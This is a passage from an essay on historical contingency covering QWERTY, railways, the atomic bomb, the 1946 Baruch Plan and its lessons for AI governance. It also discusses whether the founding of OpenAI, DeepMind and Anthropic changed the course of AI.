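The winning technology need not be the better one. Suppose everybody initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and each adopter raises the value of A by 0.1 or of B by 0.5, depending on which they choose. Everybody chooses A, which is worth 12 after twenty adopters. B would have been worth 18 if those twenty had chosen it instead.

Arthur thought that something like this had happened to the steam car. Petrol cars gained a small lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, large manufacturers switched to them, and steam could no longer catch up. He cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. This is suggestive, but a design study is weaker evidence than seventy years of driving would be.

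### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes found that the typing bars of his early machines jammed, and in 1873 he rearranged the letters so that the bars for most words came up from different directions. Typists learned his layout, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and schools taught what employers used. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in 1932 and claimed it was much faster. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the world was stuck with the worse keyboard, and repeated a claim that a typist who switched to Dvorak's would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

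Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Much of the case for Dvorak's layout came from a 1944 US Navy study in which Dvorak himself was apparently involved. *The Dvorak Keyboard* calls the study biased at best and fabricated at worst. In the 1950s Earle Strong ran a better-controlled test for the US government and did not find the promised advantage. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters reply that Liebowitz and Margolis also distorted the evidence and left out relevant facts about Strong. The large advantage that David assumed now looks very doubtful, though a small one remains possible.

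Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, also separate three claims. The first is that an early accident fixed the result but did no harm. The second is that it led to a result people regret, although nobody could have known better when they chose. The third is that people ended up with the worse option even though they knew of a better one and had a feasible way of reaching it. Only the third describes a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rarely true, because whoever stands to gain from the better option has a reason to organise the switch. Arthur's model leaves this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology. An owner could offer B cheaply to the first few customers and recover the money later.

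However, the dispute over typing speeds hardly matters to the question of contingency. If the two layouts are equally good, efficiency can't explain why the world uses QWERTY, but Sholes's choice and its early adoption can. The form of the keyboard depended on him, though it is much less clear whether that form had any important effects.

### What were the railways worth?

In his 1964 study of American railways, Robert Fogel tried to measure their importance by estimating how much more it would have cost to send the farm goods that trains carried in 1890 by wagon, river and canal. The added cost was under 2 per cent of national income once he allowed for the extra canals and better roads that Americans would probably have built. Extending the method to all freight gave a figure below 5 per cent. The economy was growing by about 4 per cent a year, so on this estimate the railways were worth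 little more than a year's growth.

Critics, including David, doubted that canals could have carried so much extra traffic at the prices they charged in 1890, and objected that Fogel ignored industries that grew up because transport was fast and cheap. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck re-examined the question in 2016 with a model of each county's access to markets. They found that farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value without railways and that new canals would have made up little of the loss, but the cost to the whole economy was still only about 3 per cent of national income. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later added manufacturing and put the loss of national productivity at roughly a quarter. Their figure is much larger because they assume that many factories were using less labour and capital than was efficient, so the expansion railways brought was worth far more than it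 cost.

Nobody has settled which assumption is right. But even the largest estimate measures the value of railways, not of any one inventor. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails in 1804, and at least three other British teams had built one by 1814, including George Stephenson's. Without Stephenson, somebody else would probably have built a railway a few years later.

### The bomb, and when a delay matters

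A few years can be decisive. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries understood that a chain reaction might be possible. That knowledge was almost inevitable. Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all looked into building an atomic weapon during the war, but only the United States, with British and Canadian help, had one by 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with much help from its spies.

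The United States built an atomic bomb during the war and Germany did not because only the American government decided to pay for a full programme. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American national income in its peak year, and many of the scientists who pressed for it believed they were racing Hitler. Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep it secret. In August 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt approved a full programme in October 1941. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against one because it would take three or four years and use materials and workers needed for other weapons.

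The mistake is only part of the explanation. British calculations that a bomb was feasible also impressed officials in Washington, and a country at war could want such a weapon whatever its enemy was doing. By the end of 1944, captured papers had shown that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of this finding. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains why the project began better than why it continued.

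Without that fear, the United States might have waited until peacetime, when the cost would have been harder to justify. A one-year delay would have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the war with Japan would have ended differently. If the bomb had been built after Stalin's death in March 1953, different people would have negotiated over international control of it.

Most delays matter less, because the late technology ends up doing what the early one would have done. But a delay of a few years can change the final result if the technology arrives too late to affect an event such as the end of a war, if a rival design gains a lead of the kind Arthur described, or if another owner gets control of the technology first and can keep competitors out. Some losses are also permanent even when the technology eventually arrives. For example, patients who had limbs amputated in the 1830s had surgery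 before anaesthesia was available.

### Deep learning and language models

Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple computing units to find patterns in data. Large language models apply it to enormous amounts of text. Several teams pursued some of the steps that led to these models, while only one team pursued others.

| Step | Who else was close? | What probably depended on the first team |
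|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the standard method of training networks (1970–86) | Several people worked it out separately | Very little |
| ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs (2009) | Nobody with careful labels on that scale | Timing, perhaps by a few years |
| AlexNet, a deep network trained on graphics chips that won the 2012 ImageNet contest | A Swiss group had won smaller contests this way in 2011 | Timing, by a year or so |
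| The transformer, the network design behind most language models (2017) | Teams with other fast designs, but not this one | Form |
| Training first on plain text, then on a specific task (2018) | Four teams published versions within ten months | Very little |
| GPT-3, about ten times larger than earlier models of its type (2020) | Nobody at that size, though imitators followed within a year | Timing |

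AlexNet shows why the size of a victory is a poor guide to contingency. The Toronto team's error rate was about 15 per cent and the runner-up's was 26, but the team was not as far ahead of its time as that gap suggests. The Swiss results show that others already had the main ingredients, and the video game industry was making the necessary chips cheaper every year. ImageNet is a better candidate for a singleton. Many researchers in 2009 were trying to improve their algorithms, and few saw that a much larger set of pictures would help more. It fits Clancy's description of an idea whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

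The quick imitation of GPT-3 is weaker evidence of inevitability than it seems, because the imitators had read about GPT-3. They could build such a model once they knew it was worth the money, but they might not have taken the risk first. But researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported in 2017 that errors fell predictably as models and data sets grew, so the case for scaling up was already public. A delay of one to three years therefore seems more likely than one of ten, however much OpenAI's existence affected the timing.

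Of the inventions discussed here, the transformer is most like QWERTY. Eight researchers at Google designed it for translation, weeks after a team at Facebook published a fast translation system of a different kind. Once other laboratories adopted it, programmers and chip designers adapted their products to it, which made it more attractive to the next laboratory. In 2023 a different design called Mamba matched transformers twice its size in tests on small language models. This suggests that capable language models did not require the transformer, but it does not suggest that they would have arrived as soon without it.

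A delay in AI also tends to shrink, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If a laboratory had first trained GPT-3 two years later, it would have paid less and could have moved on to the next model sooner afterwards. But the delay might still have put a different company in front, and it would have given governments longer to write rules before hundreds of millions of people were using the technology.

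## Could atomic energy have been put under international control in 1946?

In January 1946 the United States had about seven atomic bombs, and no other country had any. That month the first United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to rid the world of these weapons while allowing peaceful uses of atomic energy. It was too late to reverse the wartime decision to build the bomb, but governments were still discussing who should control it. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

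### The American plan and the Soviet reply

Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. Its technical advisers worked under David Lilienthal, head of a federal electricity agency, and took most of their ideas from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, argued that a ban backed by inspections would not be enough, because any country with its own uranium plants could use them to make bombs.

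The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the advisers thought would be hard to use in a bomb. The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and materials in stages, and would hand over its finished bombs last.

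President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN commission. Baruch kept the staged transfer but left mining to private industry and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. No Security Council member would be able to veto the punishment.

He presented this version, the Baruch Plan, on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. Under it, the United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would enforce the ban through its own laws. On 30 December the commission approved the main points of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. The commission reported in May 1948 that it had reached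 an impasse, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Five possible turning points

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about new technologies such as AI, and judged that the failure was overdetermined. One way to test this judgment is to look for decisions that could have gone differently. The table draws mainly on their history.

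| Alternative | Did anyone consider it? | Who could have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Moscow about the bomb before using it (1944) | Yes. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed it to Roosevelt and Churchill | Roosevelt, preferably with Churchill's agreement |
| Offer Moscow a direct deal (September 1945) | Yes. Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed it to the cabinet | Truman |
| Appoint someone other than Baruch (March 1946) | Atomic scientists disliked the appointment, but it caught them unprepared | Truman |
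| Leave the veto alone (June 1946) | Yes. Acheson and others thought abolishing it was pointless | Baruch or Truman |
| Disarm and inspect in parallel (1945–48) | In part. Each side briefly relaxed its position on the order of steps | Truman and Stalin together |

The first four changes are minimal rewrites, since one or two people could have made each of them. It is much harder to say how Stalin would have responded.

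### Approaching Stalin directly

Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He warned them of a future arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe the main effect was to make the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

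Like Bohr, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, favored international control. In September 1944 they told Stimson that other countries could catch up within about four years, and recommended sharing scientific information and creating an international inspection body. Roosevelt could therefore have adopted a policy similar to Bohr's on the advice of his own officials.

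The best argument for an approach in 1944 is that Stalin would have had less to give up, because he did not begin a crash bomb programme until August 1945, after Hiroshima. But Soviet spies had already told him about the American project, so an official announcement would have been a friendly gesture and not news. Bohr also had no plan for checking whether countries kept their promises. An early approach might have reduced Stalin's distrust, but there is little reason to think it would have removed his desire for a bomb once he had seen what one could do.

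In July 1945, Stimson wanted to demand political freedoms inside the Soviet Union before co-operating with it. In September, just before he retired, he instead proposed a "covenant" in which the Soviets would not develop atomic weapons, while the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. His memorandum was so unclear that some people at the cabinet meeting thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb itself.

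*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer later took a similar view, criticising the United States for relying on UN meetings with little real power instead of dealing directly with the Soviet leadership. Stalin could probably have accepted Stimson's covenant more easily than any later American offer, because it involved no inspectors. But without inspectors, it could not have stopped him from building a bomb in secret. Truman might therefore have obtained an agreement in 1945, but it would not have controlled atomic energy.

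### A different envoy, or a different clause

Truman's choice of Baruch seems an obvious mistake. Baruch filled his team with friends who knew little about atomic energy, and he insisted on his own plan because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Truman soon regretted choosing him.

But Truman had picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Secretary of State James Byrnes had kept powerful members of Congress out of atomic diplomacy in late 1945, and they had undermined his efforts. Any treaty would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A more conciliatory envoy might therefore have improved the plan's chances at the UN but worsened them in Washington.

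It is also doubtful that the Soviets would have accepted the original Acheson-Lilienthal report if Lilienthal had presented it to the UN unchanged. Summerscales describes them as cautiously interested in it. But Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French scientist who advised his country's delegation at the talks, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that Gromyko gave a speech in 1947 calling international ownership and management of atomic plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". This was the report's central idea, and Baruch had weakened it. The report also made a worldwide survey of uranium the authority's first task, which would have brought foreign officials into the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up any bombs.

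The veto clause was the easiest part of the plan to change. The Soviet Union objected to it especially strongly because it had made the veto a condition of joining the UN. Yet the clause gave the United States almost nothing. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they wished, even by declaring war. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had stressed the clause so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise. Dropping it would have removed one Soviet objection, but an agreement would still have required Stalin to accept foreign ownership and inspection.

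### Bombs first or inspectors first?

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Wallace observed that the Soviets had only two secrets to bargain with, how far their atomic research had advanced and how much uranium they had. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would have had to reveal both at the start, while the United States went on making bombs. If the Americans had then abandoned the process, they would have kept both their bombs and what they had learned. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own.

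A compromise could have paired each American step with a Soviet one. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs when the uranium survey began, then dismantled some each time inspectors gained access to another group of Soviet sites. Both governments sometimes loosened their demands. In December 1945 Byrnes took a plan to Moscow that allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one had finished. He also left out key passages on stages, which upset Truman, and had to put them back. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet delegation offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. But nearly three years separated these concessions, and by the time of the second, the Soviets were blockading West Berlin and were less than a year from testing a bomb.

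Goldschmidt notes that American disarmament would have been unusually easy to verify in these years, because the United States had too few bombs to hide a significant number. Inspecting the Soviet Union without endangering it was much harder, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have located the plants that American bombers would need to hit. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviets from getting the bomb, and American planners struggled to find targets because they knew so little about Soviet sites. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection system that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

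### What Stalin's cables show

Documents from Stalin's personal files show some of what happened on the Soviet side. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter from Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation. He warned his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because they seemed to oppose any verification. About two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

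These messages barely help us judge whether Stalin was ready to make a deal or only wanted to look reasonable while his scientists finished the bomb, because he would have had good reason to approve the same words either way. Skobeltsyn's letter slightly favours the second explanation, because he was worried about how the Soviet position appeared. The Wilson Center likewise finds that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the talks but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

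The Soviet bomb programme is stronger evidence of what Stalin wanted, because it was so expensive. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that it cost more than the American one, in a country devastated by the war. The first Soviet reactor started up less than a week before the UN commission's vote in December 1946.

About forty years later, Gromyko said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb programme. Gromyko had known Stalin and conducted the negotiations, so his opinion deserves some weight, although he gave it with hindsight. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. His testimony is good evidence that Stalin would have refused the offers he actually received, but weaker evidence that he would have refused a credible American offer to disarm.

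### Was the failure overdetermined?

Such an offer would have faced strong opposition in Washington. American forces were shrinking rapidly after the war, and many officials relied on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army. In the summer of 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that ended atomic co-operation even with Britain. Many policymakers saw little urgency because they expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb.

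This case resembles the example of the dictator struck by two fatal bullets. Even if Truman had offered terms that Stalin could accept, the Senate would probably have rejected them, and Stalin would probably have refused any plan the Senate supported. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would not have been enough to secure international control. Their conclusion is convincing for full international ownership of atomic energy.

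They think that success would have required radically different circumstances, such as equal military power, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or leaders who cared far more about the distant future. They also include Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 among these circumstances. One historian has speculated that his successors might have been more accommodating. But his death would not have been a radical change, because he was in his mid-sixties and in poor health, and leaders often die in office. Its effect is more doubtful. When he did die, in 1953, his successors sought better relations with the West but continued to build nuclear weapons.

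Better foresight might not have helped either. Bush and Conant's forecast of about four years proved accurate, and if Truman had believed it, he might have tried harder to reach an agreement. But he might also have considered attacking before the Soviets had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that a more alarming assessment of the Soviet programme, with better intelligence about its sites, would have made a preventive strike more realistic.

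### Would a smaller agreement have been easier?

The best case for a missed chance rests on a proposal for inspections without international ownership. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed that countries keep their own mines and reactors, while an international commission inspected them periodically and investigated suspected violations. Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues the next day that the odds of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to "perhaps one in fifty". Hindsight couldn't have influenced his estimate, and he still thought failure was overwhelmingly likely.

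The commission rejected the proposal in April 1948 by nine votes to two, after Goldschmidt helped write a statement calling it inadequate. He later wondered whether he had helped destroy a unique opportunity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, relied on a system similar to the one in the rejected proposal. Goldschmidt still doubts that either superpower would have given up the bomb in 1948, but he thinks serious talks could have led to an early non-proliferation treaty, with only two nuclear powers and small arsenals, before either had a hydrogen bomb.

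In *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, Wu similarly faults American policymakers for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. But in 1947 the Soviets still insisted that the weapons ban take effect before the inspection agreement was concluded. Goldschmidt accepts that the Soviets may have offered inspections only because they were sure the West would refuse.

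The later treaty is also an imperfect precedent, because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. In 1947, the same rule would have left the United States with the bomb and the Soviet Union without it. Inspections of only those countries without a bomb programme would have been easier to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which took on this more limited role, might then have opened some years before 1957. This could have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but would have done little to restrain the superpowers.

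A ban on nuclear tests would have been easier to enforce than a ban on weapons, because inspectors would not have needed to enter every plant. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust far from the site. But a ban in 1946 would have preserved the American monopoly, since the United States had already tested its bomb. A fairer opportunity came in 1952, when Bush urged the government to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement to ban such tests. Neither side had yet exploded a hydrogen bomb, so both would have given up something similar. The United States went ahead with its test that November.

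Washington could also have tried to delay the Soviet bomb without Moscow's consent. On 12 August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how Americans had built the bomb. Groves supported publication and mistakenly thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and it helped the Soviet programme. Keeping the report secret might have gained some time. Groves tried to monopolise the world's uranium, but the Soviets found enough ore. A delay would have been valuable only if governments had used it to negotiate, and a longer American monopoly would have given Washington less reason to negotiate quickly.

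### How writers on AI use the episode

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now everywhere in debates about AI policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some treat the 1946 plans as a model, including Emery-Xu and colleagues, who revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control and argue that new technologies may need solutions on that scale. Others see the plans as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

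Zaidi and Dafoe find that a radical proposal can become official policy within months if a technology is frightening enough, but that powerful supporters may abandon it just as quickly. They also find that secrecy damaged American decisions. Few officials knew how many bombs existed, and one military plan from January 1946 assumed there were 196. Finally, they suggest that officials near the end of their careers, such as Stimson, may be more willing to propose idealistic policies because they have less to lose.

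*The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, compares the Baruch Plan with proposals to restrain superintelligent AI. It suggests that a limited enforcement agency may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, and the history supports this. The five turning points give little support to the post's other claim, that "a few small changes to history" could have avoided much of the danger.

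Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between AI and atomic energy. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies build most AI and already sell it around the world. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do before the talks began, but governments may have to act on AI before they see such a clear demonstration. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate against an attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being an advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI research as largely public in 2021, but that difference has shrunk because leading companies now keep many of their methods secret.

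The comparison with AI works best for physical inputs. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that AI might suit a nuclear-style system if it poses serious risks, requires substantial resources, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Advanced computer chips could then play the role that uranium played in 1946. But the Acheson-Lilienthal report greatly underestimated the supply of uranium, and it was wrong that denaturing fuel could keep peaceful and military uses apart. Separating the uses of AI may be harder still, because the same model can help to defend a computer network or attack one. Gibbons also quotes the argument that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful AI model to the public.

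The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites historical precedents for many of its provisions but warns that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a plan, not that the plan will work. The Baruch Plan offers even less support, because governments never carried it out.

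## Did the founding of particular AI laboratories change the course of AI?

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". That December he, Musk and others launched OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that later created ChatGPT. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages from court filings and OpenAI's posts.

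Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI's founders, the founders of both laboratories worried that advanced AI could be dangerous and set out to build it themselves. How much the three laboratories changed the course of AI depends on how easily each founding could have failed, and on who would have done the same work instead.

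### How easily could OpenAI have failed?

Altman testified in 2026 that he almost gave up the idea of founding OpenAI because Google seemed hopelessly far ahead (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The next obstacle was hiring. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone joining OpenAI. Musk immediately asked whether Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had helped build AlexNet, had given a firm yes. Sutskever gave his word that day, and later testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. Sutskever staying at Google would be a minimal rewrite of history, since he only had to accept an offer that most people would have taken. OpenAI might still have opened without him,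 but as a much weaker laboratory.

Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment to OpenAI and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He eventually gave $38 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By mid-2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. The founders decided they needed a for-profit company to raise more money, and Musk wanted to control it. In September Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018, and that December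 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at zero unless it changed dramatically.

But OpenAI had several possible sources of money. In March 2018 Altman said that four or five large companies were interested in investing for a capped return. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) describes Microsoft executives who doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough. Windows Central quotes an email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, feared that the researchers would "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Confino (2024) reports that in a June 2019 email Scott said rivals' progress had made him "very, very worried". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the email explained why he wanted to go ahead (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*), and Microsoft invested $1 billion the following month.

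Scott's fear of Amazon doesn't prove that Amazon would have paid as much. Still, with several companies interested, Microsoft's choice probably affected who gained access to OpenAI's technology more than whether OpenAI survived. OpenAI was most fragile in 2015, when its founding depended on a few people who could easily have stayed where they were.

### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission. After a three-week trial in spring 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The jurors believed he had known about the alleged conduct more than three years before filing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal, though the judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact (Taha,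 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*).

Since the verdict rested on the deadline, it didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, let alone what would have happened if they had kept OpenAI a non-profit. The testimony and emails are more useful, although the witnesses had much to gain. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that Musk told the court he had come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding. His claim to the idea is weakened by an email exchange from May 2015, in which Altman proposed a laboratory and Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

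Musk's wider claim to have been indispensable has better support. In February 2023 Altman texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", according to Fortune (2026). Altman wrote this before the lawsuit, but he was trying to placate Musk, who had been publicly attacking OpenAI, so he might have written it even if it wasn't true. The emails of late 2015 are stronger evidence because they show what Musk did. He raised the announced funding tenfold and offered to call any recruit who was wavering.

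GeekWire cautions that the Microsoft emails filed as exhibits in the lawsuit are a partial record selected to support Musk's case. A historian would also want Amazon's files, to see whether Amazon had planned an offer, and Google's, to see how close Google came to releasing its own chatbot.

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

Altman's 2015 email is good evidence that he believed AI was unstoppable, but weak evidence that it was. He was trying to win over a rich partner, and the claim made his proposal more attractive whether or not it was true. He also gave no timeframe. Even if AI were impossible to prevent over a century, it could still be easy to delay by five years, and that would not mean any particular laboratory had to exist.

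The founders' more specific forecasts were inaccurate. In July 2017 Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. Musk dismissed OpenAI's chances about eighteen months before it published GPT-3.

Believing that someone else will build a technology can also help make that true. Suppose two laboratories both prefer that nobody build a dangerous system soon, but each would hate for the other to build it alone. The invented figures show how much the first laboratory values each result, and the second has the same preferences.

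| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 4 | 6 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 10 |

If the first laboratory thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will build, building is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 on average, and holding back is worth only 1. If it thinks the chance is 20 per cent, building is worth 5.6 and holding back 8. Building is the better choice whenever the chance is above 50 per cent. Two laboratories that both expect a race will therefore race and get 4 each, although they could have had 10 each if both had expected restraint. The temptation to build grows if the first to succeed gains a lasting lead. Wang reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the court that the first to succeed would gain such a lead.

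The emails show people at several organisations using this reasoning. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because of Google. In February 2016 Musk wanted to pay recruits more because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Microsoft then funded OpenAI partly because Scott feared falling behind Google. Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that a laboratory that published its research but couldn't afford to compete might make things worse, because Google could copy its advances and apply them on a larger scale.

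Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project is apt in a way he may not have intended, because many of the project's scientists thought they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, which Germany had decided not to pursue. Google, however, was trying to build advanced AI in 2015, and the founders had good reason to expect it to continue. They could not know how fast it would move without a rival.

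Elon Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He said that founding it, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had accelerated AI, which he hadn't intended (transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). His account deserves some weight because he is admitting that he helped cause what he had feared. But it also gives him a large part in history, and he used it to explain why he had since "join[ed] the club" by starting xAI. He added that all roads seemed to lead to acceleration. If they do, AI would have sped up without OpenAI too, and his decision mattered less than he suggests.

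### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's founding was probably the easiest of the three to prevent. In 2010 few investors would pay for research into general AI with no product in sight. Hassabis and Legg reached Peter Thiel, one of their first backers, through a conference on the future of AI. Without his money they might well have gone back to university research. The sale to Google could also have gone differently, since Facebook had tried to buy the company, and Musk, an early investor, had tried to keep Google from getting it.

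DeepMind's most important effect on language models may have been indirect. Its early successes were in games, but its sale to Google helped convince Musk that Google had a near-monopoly on AI, which gave him a reason to back OpenAI. Without DeepMind, that reason would have been weaker but would still have existed, because Google had its own AI team, Google Brain, from 2011.

Anthropic's founding was harder to prevent once its founders had decided to leave OpenAI. Several of them had built GPT-3, so investors had good reason to believe they could build another large model, and the company raised $124 million in its first months. The decision to leave was less certain, because it followed disagreements about safety and commercial plans that OpenAI's leaders might have settled differently.

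Anthropic also came close to taking over OpenAI, the company its founders had left. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and, before he returned days later, discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run both companies. CTech reports Sutskever's testimony that he was "not excited" about it. The merger was a near miss in that the people discussing it had the legal authority to pursue it. But most of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them, so even if the directors had agreed to merge, Anthropic might have gained a company without its staff.

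### An imagined history without the laboratories

In *How OpenAI*, the AI policy researcher Manheim describes OpenAI as effectively alone in large language models until 2021. He leaves open whether it lost that lead because the technology was too lucrative for one non-profit to keep, or because Altman drove its best people away.

Manheim has also written a fictional history in which nobody took the dangers of general AI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Large language models appear in 2021 as a dull service that cloud companies sell to other businesses. Nobody spends much on making them larger until the mid-2020s. By then chips are so much cheaper that progress is very fast, and by 2028 companies have handed much of their work to systems whose safety almost nobody has studied. He argues that a later start would not necessarily have been safer. The story is detailed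 enough to judge by the rules for plausible counterfactuals, though he doesn't offer it as evidence.

| Rule | How well the story does |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Mixed. It gives dates, but removes the laboratories and the worry about AI together, so the effect of each is unclear |
| Consistent assumptions | Weak. AI firms buy fewer chips for years, yet chips improve enough for a rapid recovery |
| Minimal rewrite | Poor. Several thinkers never meet or never worry, and three laboratories disappear |
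| Fit with theory and evidence | Mixed. Cheaper computing does help latecomers, but Google was cautious about releasing chatbots |
| Projectability | Untested. The story doesn't say which other late technologies caught up in this way |
| Limited time span | Poor. It needs many steps over almost two decades |
| Redirecting counterfactuals | Good. Profits from ordinary business uses bring larger models back |
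| Comparison with rivals | Missing. It never considers a Google that leads slowly and cautiously |

Chips are the most serious problem. To solve it, Manheim also assumes that European regulators push ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, into licensing its technology to other firms. That assumption is unrelated to whether anyone worried about AI, and without it the late surge would be slower.

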